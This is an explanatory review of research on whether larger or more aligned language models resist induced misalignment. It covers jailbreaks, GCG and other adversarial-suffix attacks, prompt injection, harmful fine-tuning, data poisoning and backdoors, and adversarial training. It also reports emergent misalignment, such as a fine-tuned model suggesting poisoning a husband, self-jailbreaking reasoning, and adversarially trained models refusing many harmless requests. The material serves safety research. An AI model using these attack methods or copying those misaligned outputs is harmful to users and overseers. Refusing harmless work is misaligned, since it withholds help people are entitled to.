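# Evidence that larger or more heavily aligned language models resist induced misalignment

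## What induced misalignment is, and what would count as resisting it

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Alignment is the part of this work meant to make the model behave as its developer intends, which for commercial assistants includes refusing to help with serious crimes and not deceiving the user. Induced misalignment is harmful or deceptive behaviour brought about in a model that did not show it before. A user can induce it with a prompt, a customer by training the model further on bad examples, and a developer by accident, through a flaw in the training data.

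Several research groups have reported that larger models, or models with more alignment training, are easier to push into misaligned behaviour. If this were generally true, developers would make their models more fragile by improving them. Other experiments have found no such tendency, or the opposite one. The results are hard to compare because researchers attack models in different ways and mean different things by "easier".

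### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the network. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and "70B" means 70 billion. Most developers keep the details of training secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for the Allen Institute for AI's models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training.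 Its data are more specialised than the pretraining text but still include some general text.

At this point the model just continues whatever text it receives, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations that contain the answers its developer wants. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3 went through all three. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Anthropic, for instance, says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was meant to make its behaviour fit the values in a written constitution.

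Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at about 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total, and much of that was for mathematics, code and following instructions. Some researchers infer that safety training must have only a weak influence on a model. This inference is disputable, but it underlies much of the argument about prior alignment.

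### Routes to misalignment

The attack that takes the fewest resources is a jailbreak, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It is a prompt or conversation that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer.

Harmful fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) describes an attacker who either holds the weights of a released or stolen model, or pays for the developer's own fine-tuning service. The attacker cannot afford to train a model from scratch, but can train an existing one on harmful questions and answers until the budget runs out. This happens after release and needs no stealth. In data poisoning, somebody else does the training, so the attacker has to hide a small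 share of harmful examples in otherwise ordinary training data. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger.

Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that trains relatively few numbers and leaves the original weights fixed. For a large weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices B and A and uses W + (α/r)·BA in place of W. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the added term. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) uses rank 32 and α = 64. At that rank, LoRA trains about 1.6% as many numbers as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds.

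LoRA can make models hard to compare because it may not affect them all equally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning eight open-weight models on thirteen harmful datasets. In one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the misalignment rate hardly moved, from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest the model's unusual architecture as a possible explanation, since in 48 of its 64 layers LoRA did not modify the pathway that carries information between tokens. Until someone repeats the test with full fine-tuning, the result is weak evidence about the model's alignment.

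The last route is fine-tuning on one narrow bad task. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that this can make a model misbehave in general, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes, and nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, where the original model gave none, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports a rate of 5.9% on a larger set of questions. In one example, the researchers wrote that they had had enough of their husband, and the model suggested baking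 him muffins laced with antifreeze.

Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues define it more strictly, as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and does not come from the model getting worse at everything. A model trained to give bad medical advice does not qualify if its bad behaviour is limited to medical advice. Emergent misalignment is also different from losing the habit of refusal, so a study that counts only refusals can miss it. Betley's model still refused to supply a napalm recipe. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, their misaligned model refused 98.1% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the original.

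### Size and prior alignment

A model's susceptibility is how readily a given attack or training set induces misalignment in it. The susceptibility claim is that "better" models are more susceptible, where "better" can mean larger or more heavily aligned. The two versions need separate evidence because a model's size doesn't determine how well aligned it is.

In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. Owain Evans, who leads the group, told Quanta Magazine that this suggested larger models might be more vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein later found a correlation of 0.67 between parameter count and the damage from insecure code, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists a finding that larger models pick up harmful behaviour from poisoned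 data more readily. The intuition is that larger models learn more from each example and generalise further from it, which should apply to harmful examples as much as to useful ones.

But the general observation that large models learn fast should apply to safety training too. A larger model may take in more of what its developer taught it, and may be better at recognising a harmful request in disguise. It may also be able to learn a narrow bad task without changing anything else. We can't tell from that observation alone which effect is stronger.

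The other form concerns prior alignment, meaning how well aligned a model is before the attack, by some stated measure. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) argues that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to misalign it. On this view, a well-behaved model needs a clear internal distinction between good and bad conduct, and an adversary can exploit that clarity by reversing the distinction.

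Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They model training as data compression and derive that when a small new dataset disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. Olmo 3 has about 130 times as many pretraining tokens as post-training tokens, so on this theory what it learned in post-training would erode roughly 130 times as fast as what it learned in pretraining, up to a constant. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs in series under the same pull, where the softer spring stretches more. They also report that more deeply aligned models return faster towards their pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned to reverse their alignment.

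The spring analogy is not decisive, because adding alignment data stiffens the soft spring, which by the same formula should slow its stretching. Intuitively, more safety training also leaves an attacker more to undo. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an experiment that fits this intuition. It used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, for producing incorrect information or vulnerable code. Broad misalignment appeared most strongly in a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The experiment covers only one model from one company, but comparing versions of the same model with and without refusal training tests the prior-alignment claim more directly than comparing unrelated models that differ in alignment.

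### Three measures of resistance

Suppose two models go through the same harmful fine-tuning. We can compare how often each misbehaves afterwards (the level), how much worse each became (the loss), or how much harmful data or compute it takes to bring each to a given rate of misbehaviour (the effort). These measures can rank the models differently, as in the invented example below.

| Invented example | Strongly aligned model | Weakly aligned model |
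|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour before the attack | 2% | 30% |
| Misbehaviour after 1,000 harmful examples | 20% | 40% |
| Loss in percentage points | 18 | 10 |
| Loss as a share of the room left to worsen | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Harmful examples needed to reach 40% | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The strongly aligned model loses more but still ends up misbehaving half as often, and an attacker who wants a model that misbehaves 40% of the time needs three times the resources to get there. Readers of a paper that reported only the loss could fairly conclude that alignment had made the model more susceptible. Some real results may follow a similar pattern. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises experiments by Ji and colleagues in which models trained on more aligned data performed better at first and then deteriorated faster. The speed of the decline alone doesn't show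 which models performed worse in the end.

The fourth row of the table follows Domingues and colleagues, who divide the rise in misbehaviour by the largest rise possible, giving (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. This lets them compare behaviours with very different starting rates, but it can also make a modest change look large. Deception had starting rates between 46% and 70% in their models, so a given score for deception represents a much smaller rise in percentage points than the same score for a behaviour that began near zero.

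The measured loss also depends on the baseline. Schreiber and Goldstein compare each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to exclude the damage that any fine-tuning can do. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the insecure GPT-4o scored 63.5%, the secure copy 83.0% and the untouched model 75.5%. The loss is therefore 19.5 points against the copy and 12 against the original. The choice of baseline matters even more when relating loss to prior alignment. Across their models, those that started with better scores fell further (a correlation of −0.60), but this relation nearly disappeared (−0.15) when they measured the fall against the secure copy. Part of any such correlation may be a measurement artifact, because a model near the bottom of the scale has little room to fall, and a random error that raises a starting score raises the measured loss by the same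 amount.

Rosati and colleagues give the clearest definitions of resistance in terms of the effort an attack takes. The defender sets a threshold of acceptable harm. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training takes it over the threshold, and weak resistance if crossing it takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Current defences seem to offer weak resistance at best. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that BECON, a recent method for hardening open-weight models, slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and that models protected by two older defences end up about as harmful under the strongest attacks.

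Rosati and colleagues recommend setting the threshold at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before the attack. That is sensible for judging one defence on one model, but it makes comparisons between models depend on their starting levels again, because a model that starts out less harmful gets a stricter limit. In the invented case, the strongly aligned model would fail once it passed 2%, and the other only once it passed 30%.

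### Degrees of counterevidence

The mildest result against the susceptibility claim comes from Domingues and colleagues, who report no clear relation between model size and emergent misalignment. This is enough to show that bigger models do not always fare worse, but it is weak evidence that size has no effect, because the study could easily have missed a real trend. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the largest model has 70 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

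A reversed relation, in which larger or better-aligned models resist better, is stronger evidence. If little else varies, it contradicts the claim outright in that setting. Size comparisons are most convincing within one model family trained with one recipe, because models from different companies also differ in age, data and safety training. The best way to test the effect of prior alignment is to give copies of one base model different amounts of alignment training, then subject them all to the same attack.

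Or better models may be more susceptible to some attacks and less susceptible to others, in which case a developer has to ask which attacks a model will face. Canale sorts published trends by risk and finds jailbreak results in both directions, as well as some with no trend. Larger models need fewer examples to fall to one kind of jailbreak. But larger models trained on human feedback were harder for human testers to break. In another comparison, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, size made no difference within families. Most of the comparisons in Canale's survey cover only two to five model sizes. For data poisoning and harmful fine-tuning, the survey lists one study in which larger models did worse, several that report no trend with size, and none in which larger models did better.

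## Adversarial training works better on larger models

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by attacking it during training. The developer searches for inputs on which the current model fails, adds them to the training data with the right answers, and trains on the mixture. The developer then repeats the process, because the updated model fails on different inputs. Ordinary examples stay in the mixture so that the model does not forget its original task. Formally, the developer wants the parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x′, y), where y is the right answer to an input x, L measures how wrong the model is, and the maximum is taken over every altered version x′ that an attacker could produce. Nobody can check every x′, so the search approximates the maximum. The same process can use simulated fine-tuning instead of altered inputs, but most of the evidence on model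 size concerns inputs.

### Classifiers from 14 million to 14 billion parameters

The most detailed study of size is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley. It used ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models suit a comparison of sizes well because their developers trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models are more capable, but their training data are not public.

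The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing the layer that outputs tokens with one that picks between two labels, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of a single task. The tasks were to recognise spam, to tell whether a film review is positive, to choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations with an AI assistant, to check whether two passwords match, and to say which of two words is longer. They used only the first four for Qwen2.5.

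A classifier's answer is right or wrong, so nobody has to judge how harmful it is. The attack success rate was the percentage of initially correct answers that the attack made wrong. Counting ordinary mistakes as successful attacks would have made small models look more fragile than they were, because they make more of them.

All the attacks add a short string that looks like gibberish to the input. The simplest draws ten random tokens and keeps redrawing until the model makes a mistake or the attack reaches its limit. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs the model's weights. It uses gradients to estimate how swapping a token would change the model's error, and shortlists replacements based on those estimates. It then tries 128 of them, keeps the best and repeats. BEAST, which does not need the weights, builds a 25-token string one token at a time.

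Before any adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. In a 2024 talk on early results, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, the senior author Adam Gleave called the pattern "a mess". GCG attacks on Pythia film-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, they succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

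A later test had similar results for reward models, which score a chat model's answers during its training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as is known, none of them had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and attacks that inserted whole sentences worked better as model size increased.

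### Fewer examples, more compute

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues added 200 attacked examples to a pool and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool. They favoured recent attacks and those the model handled worst. They also strengthened the attack over time, from 8 to 64 iterations of GCG, because a fixed attack would soon have stopped finding failures.

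After the same number of rounds, and so the same number of training examples, larger models had lower attack success rates, which means they were more sample-efficient. But they were less compute-efficient, because smaller models gained more robustness for a given amount of compute. The compute needed to process an example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so to match its compute efficiency it would have to learn as much from one example as the smallest does from 1,500.

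This matters less to a developer than it might seem, because a developer who needs a 12-billion-parameter model can't use a tiny one instead. It is more useful to compare models when each has had adversarial training equal to the same share of its pretraining compute. In that comparison, the larger Pythia models were more robust throughout, but models of all sizes improved at about the same rate. Part of the larger models' advantage therefore existed before adversarial training. This is a weaker result than "larger models learn robustness faster", but it is still evidence against the susceptibility claim.

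After adversarial training with GCG attacks, every Pythia model was at least as accurate on unaltered examples as before. Howe and colleagues also conclude that gaining robustness through adversarial training takes much less compute than gaining it by making a model bigger.

### Attacks the models had not trained on

Attackers can change their methods after a developer finishes training a model. When Howe and colleagues doubled the maximum strength of the GCG attack to 128 iterations, training against the weaker version still helped models of every size, at similar rates.

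Moving the gibberish had a more uneven effect. During training it always came at the end of the input, so a model could have learned to ignore the last ten tokens. The researchers therefore tested the models with the gibberish inserted 90% of the way through. Larger models kept getting more robust to this as training continued, while the smallest spam classifier levelled off and the smallest film-review classifier got worse. Task difficulty also mattered. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stayed robust at the new position on spam but not on harmlessness, which is much harder to classify. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more useful internal representations. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers infer it only from the models' behaviour.

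Larger models did not always benefit more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Training on random tokens gave little protection against GCG, and small models gained more from it than large ones. The researchers suspect that small models rely on simple cues, so they learn something just from seeing strange endings, while larger models need more sophisticated examples. Across two tasks, only one model brought GCG's success rate below 50%. Random tokens are a different kind of attack from GCG and a much weaker one, and the experiment does not show which difference made the training fail.

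### What attack and defence cost

Attackers also benefit from more compute. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of a successful attack, ρ/(1 − ρ), are about 10^b · κ^a, where ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the attacker's compute. If a were 0.5, quadrupling the compute would double the odds. Under GCG, a was generally smaller for larger Pythia models on four of the six tasks, so extra compute helped the attacker less. On the other two, passwords and word length, model size hardly affected a. The curve has no point beyond which attacks stop working, so adversarial training can increase the compute an attack needs but does not make attacks impossible.

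To compare attack and defense, the researchers measured how much compute an attack needs to reach a fixed success rate, such as 2%, after a given amount of adversarial training. They expressed both attack compute and adversarial training compute as shares of the target model's pretraining compute. For Pythia, one iteration of GCG takes the same share at every model size, so an attack that takes a larger share needs more iterations.

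The results lie roughly along straight lines on logarithmic axes, so A ≈ k · D^s, where A is the attacker's compute per input, D is the defender's compute, k is a constant, and s is the slope. Doubling D multiplies A by 2^s. For spam at a 2% attack success rate, the study reports that s is below 1 at every model size but doesn't give exact values, so the following example uses an illustrative s = 0.8.

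Pretraining the 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 1.2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. If adversarial training uses a thousandth of that compute and an attack on one input then uses a ten-millionth, the defence takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and the attack takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵. Both fractions come from the middle of the ranges that Howe and colleagues plot.

| Defender's compute | Compute the attacker needs for 2% success | Defence cost divided by attack cost |
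|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 10,000 |
| 2× | 1.74× | 11,500 |
| 10× | 6.3× | 15,800 |
| 1,024× | 256× | 40,000 |

If both sides double their compute, the attacker has about 15% more than it needs for a 2% success rate, so the success rate rises. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender would have to use 2.4 times as much as before. In the last row, the defender uses as much compute for adversarial training as for all of pretraining, and is worse off relative to the attacker than at the start.

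The third column compares the compute the defender uses once, to protect the model against everyone, with the compute an attacker uses on each new input. In the first row, the compute used for the defence would be enough to attack 10,000 inputs, and about 200 of those attacks would succeed. That success rate is too low for some attackers, but it's enough for someone who needs only one success.

In the formula, k depends on model size. With proportionally equal amounts of adversarial training, larger models took proportionally more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues infer that if the trend continues, a sufficiently large model could take more compute to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation, since k would have to rise by several orders of magnitude to close a gap like the one in the example.

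The slope also doesn't seem to improve with size. At a 5% success rate, it hardly changed with size for film reviews, while for spam it was about 1 for smaller models and possibly lower for larger ones. At any given size, further adversarial training therefore tends to leave the attacker relatively better off, or at best no worse off, so defenders can only hope to gain ground by building larger models. Gleave was less optimistic in 2024, saying that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, which leaves the balance about the same.

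### From classifiers to chat models

Developers can use robust classifiers to filter what a chat model receives or writes. But a chat model can go wrong in many ways, and it can look safe by refusing everything. Howe and colleagues included one test of chat models, in which larger Qwen2.5 models consistently resisted GCG better. They attribute this to the models' earlier safety training, which is plausible, but they didn't compare versions with and without it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still tests its method only on classifiers and names open-ended generation as the next step.

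Among ordinary chat models, larger ones are not reliably more robust to jailbreaks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports no significant relation between size and robustness across seven models, although seven is too few to rule one out. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that, among small models, two attacks written in meaningful language succeeded more often on the larger ones.

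Measuring attacks by the compute they use helps explain why such results vary. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. To succeed on half of the harmful requests, GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the increase is the extra compute needed to run a bigger model. Adjusted for model size, the increase is about 1.4 times. Size gave very little protection against ready-made jailbreak templates, whose success rates after ten attempts were 99% for the smallest model and 94% for the largest.

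Few researchers have adversarially trained chat models of several sizes with one method. *MixAT* (2025) makes a small comparison within the Qwen2.5 family. Its method rewords harmful requests using persuasion techniques, then slightly shifts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Shifting embeddings takes much less compute than searching for new tokens, and the rewording keeps the training close to attacks that people could type. The table shows the number of harmful requests, out of 40, on which at least one of several attacks succeeded.

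| Training | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 40 | 40 |
| Reworded requests only | 34 | 40 |
| Shifted embeddings only | 37 | 33 |
| Both combined (MixAT) | 6 | 3 |

After the same 300 training steps, the combined method did better on the larger model, at an estimated cost of $53 compared with $30 for the smaller one. This resembles the classifier results, but the difference was three requests, which could easily be chance. Training on reworded requests alone failed completely on the larger model. That model also still answered 92% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 72% for the smaller one, which suggests that the training had changed it less. A training method that works at one model size may therefore need adjusting at another.

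Refusals also complicate the best results. After the combined training, the 14-billion-parameter model answered only 40% of those harmless requests and the 32-billion-parameter model 47%, compared with about 99% for both without it. Much of their robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse, which isn't an option for a classifier with two fixed labels.

Another method, Self-RedTeam, penalises such caution. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and innocent ones to look harmful. The defender loses reward for giving harmful answers or refusing innocent requests.

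They also prove that at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, a reward model would judge every answer safe. A refusal scores zero, so the defender can always get at least zero by refusing everything, and its equilibrium score can't be negative. The attacker always picks the worst prompt for the defender, so every other prompt must score at least zero too. Real training only approaches this equilibrium, and the proof assumes the reward model judges correctly.

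The team trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Self-RedTeam made them substantially more robust than training on a fixed set of attacks did. In models that already had safety training, it cut attack success rates by up to 95%. The method therefore works at several sizes, but these results don't show that larger models gain more from it. Even a clear trend with size would be hard to interpret, because a larger model is better at both attacking and defending, so it trains against stronger attacks.

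OpenAI has since used adversarial training on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model against a varied population of defender models, using about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages, files or other material that the defender reads during a task. It found working attacks against every earlier GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model against prompt injection when the paper appeared in July 2026. This shows that adversarial training works on frontier chat models, but not how the benefit depends on scale, because GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in much more than size.

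FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives some idea of what attacks on such models cost. Its team tried to get four frontier models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four are leading commercial systems, so the difference probably comes more from each developer's safeguards than from model size.

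## Safety training and jailbreak resistance across model sizes and generations

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an Anthropic experiment that varied model size and safety training separately. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack language models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

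### Four kinds of model at three sizes

Each worker tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful in an open-ended conversation, without knowing which model was answering. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Their choices between replies were also used to train a preference model, which gives higher scores to replies that seem less harmful. The researchers scored each conversation by its worst reply.

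| Kind of model | Safety measure | Attacks at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters | Harmlessness score as size increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, just one sample conversation to set the format | 1,151; 2,587; 1,414 | Flat |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044; 2,174; 17,739 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The model writes 16 replies and the preference model picks the two least harmful | 1,445; 1,263; 1,273 | Flat, but high at every size |
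| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training rewards replies that the preference model scores highly | 2,498; 2,292; 3,081 | Rose clearly |

Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. Rejection sampling gave the strongest protection at every size, though the RLHF models matched it at 52 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues thought rejection sampling often worked by making the model evasive.

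Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Simplified, the expected score is a + b·N + c·R + d·N·R, where N is model size and R is 1 for an RLHF model and 0 for a plain one. Each unit increase in N changes the score by b for plain models and by b + d for RLHF models. The results correspond to a b near zero and a positive d, meaning that size had little or no effect by itself but made this kind of safety training more effective. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this model that also allowed for differences in skill between workers, and the pattern remained. That check was necessary because about 50 people had made some 80% of the attacks.

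The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the trend appears only in the preference model's scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. Those ratings are noisy. When three reviewers judged a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The preference model's scores have a worse problem, because RLHF trains a model to raise this kind of score, and a larger model may be better at raising it without people judging the model to be correspondingly safer.

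The preference models also grew with the models they trained, from 2.7 billion parameters for the smallest RLHF model to 52 billion for the largest, so some of the trend may come from better preference models. Rejection sampling used the same preference models and showed no trend, which counts against this explanation, although the rejection sampling models had less room to improve.

The workers also missed some weaknesses. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got harmful answers from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character. They attributed this to the model's helpfulness, which its training had also produced. So alignment training seems to have created a weakness of its own, even in the study that gives the earliest support for resistance increasing with size.

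### Teaching a model to reason about its rules

RLHF teaches a model rules indirectly, through the scores its answers receive. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 to teach its o-series models the rules directly. These reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and writes a chain of thought that applies the policy to the request. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps those that score well. It then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers approved by a grader that has the policy. This plausibly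 helps against jailbreaks because a disguised request may look unlike any harmful request in the training data, but a model that works out what the user is asking for can still apply the right rule.

OpenAI added safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training mostly taught models to decide whether to answer or refuse. In safe-completion training, the reward depends on the answer itself and is roughly the product of its helpfulness and its safety. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The model gets the highest reward by giving whatever help is safe, such as general principles without working instructions. Disguising a harmful request is therefore less useful to an attacker, because an answer can be safe whatever the user intends.

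It also changes what researchers need to measure, since a safe partial answer is neither a refusal nor a successful attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model answers unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did and refuses fewer harmless ones. The improvement therefore can't come simply from refusing more often, which was a concern with the adversarially trained chat models.

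A developer can also put the rules in the prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that a warning against jailbreaks greatly reduced their success rate. It attributes this to the model's ability to reason through the policy, but that explanation is a guess. The versions with and without reasoning both complied with 0% of harmful requests that did not use a jailbreak, so that test could not distinguish them.

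### More time to reason

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they spend more compute on reasoning. Each model's weights stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of additional reasoning. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks and did not adapt the reasoning to the type of attack. More reasoning made the models more robust across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero.

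There were important exceptions, and the team also explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models. More reasoning should help most when a rule is clear and the attack merely distracts the model from it. It is less obvious why more reasoning would help when the rule is vague, since a model that reasons for longer can end up justifying an answer.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they controlled how long each model reasoned. But this assumes that attackers see only the final answer. When attackers could also see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This could happen because longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. If each paragraph had an independent 1% chance of containing harmful content, the chance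 that at least one did would be about 10% after 10 paragraphs and 63% after 100. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because attackers can sometimes extract it and a model that uses tools while it reasons may take a harmful action before it answers.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a study that includes attacks on models that process images, proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. It therefore predicts that models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training, will gain the most, because they can still apply their safety instructions to an altered input. Less robust models should gain only when the attack is weak enough to leave the input looking familiar, and the experiments found this too. This is another interaction,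 and it runs against the susceptibility claim because better-protected models gain more from the same additional compute, although robustness to altered images is a narrow kind of prior alignment.

However, training a model to reason can weaken its safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes open-weight models that complied with harmful requests after further training on harmless material such as mathematics and code. Their chains of thought gave justifications for complying. The effect appeared in several families, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a small Phi-4 model from Microsoft and a Nemotron model from Nvidia. Measured by mathematics, these models are more capable than the originals, so in one sense they fit the claim that more capable models are more susceptible.

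However, adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety produced a 7-billion-parameter model that refused over 95% of the requests on safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning ability. This suggests that the damage came from leaving safety out of the reasoning training rather than from better reasoning itself. Refusing benchmark requests is easier than withstanding a determined attacker, though, so 50 examples may not be enough to protect a deployed model.

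### Newer generations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after release, measures resistance by the effort an attack takes. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safety rules that work on many different requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of these and other tests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested remained vulnerable to some attack, and protection still varied between companies.

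Hours of expert work measure susceptibility better than a success rate on fixed prompts, because testers can adapt to each model. Testers presumably also gain experience, which would make the true increase larger than 40-fold. However, the gap in ability between attacker and target also changes between generations, which affects success independently of safety training. Hours of human work may soon matter less, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

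Newer models also resist more known jailbreaks. *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, by the security vendor 0DIN, reports that 130 jailbreaks from the company's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, three successive Anthropic models. The last number is too low, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 partway through testing and expects to find more. The drop from 130 to 91, about 30%, is more reliable. But any catalogue of known attacks favours newer models, since their developers have had time to train them against those attacks.

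OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the more capable model, so more capable models are not always easier to jailbreak. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques and gives no reason to think that Astra would have been more robust than Sol without them.

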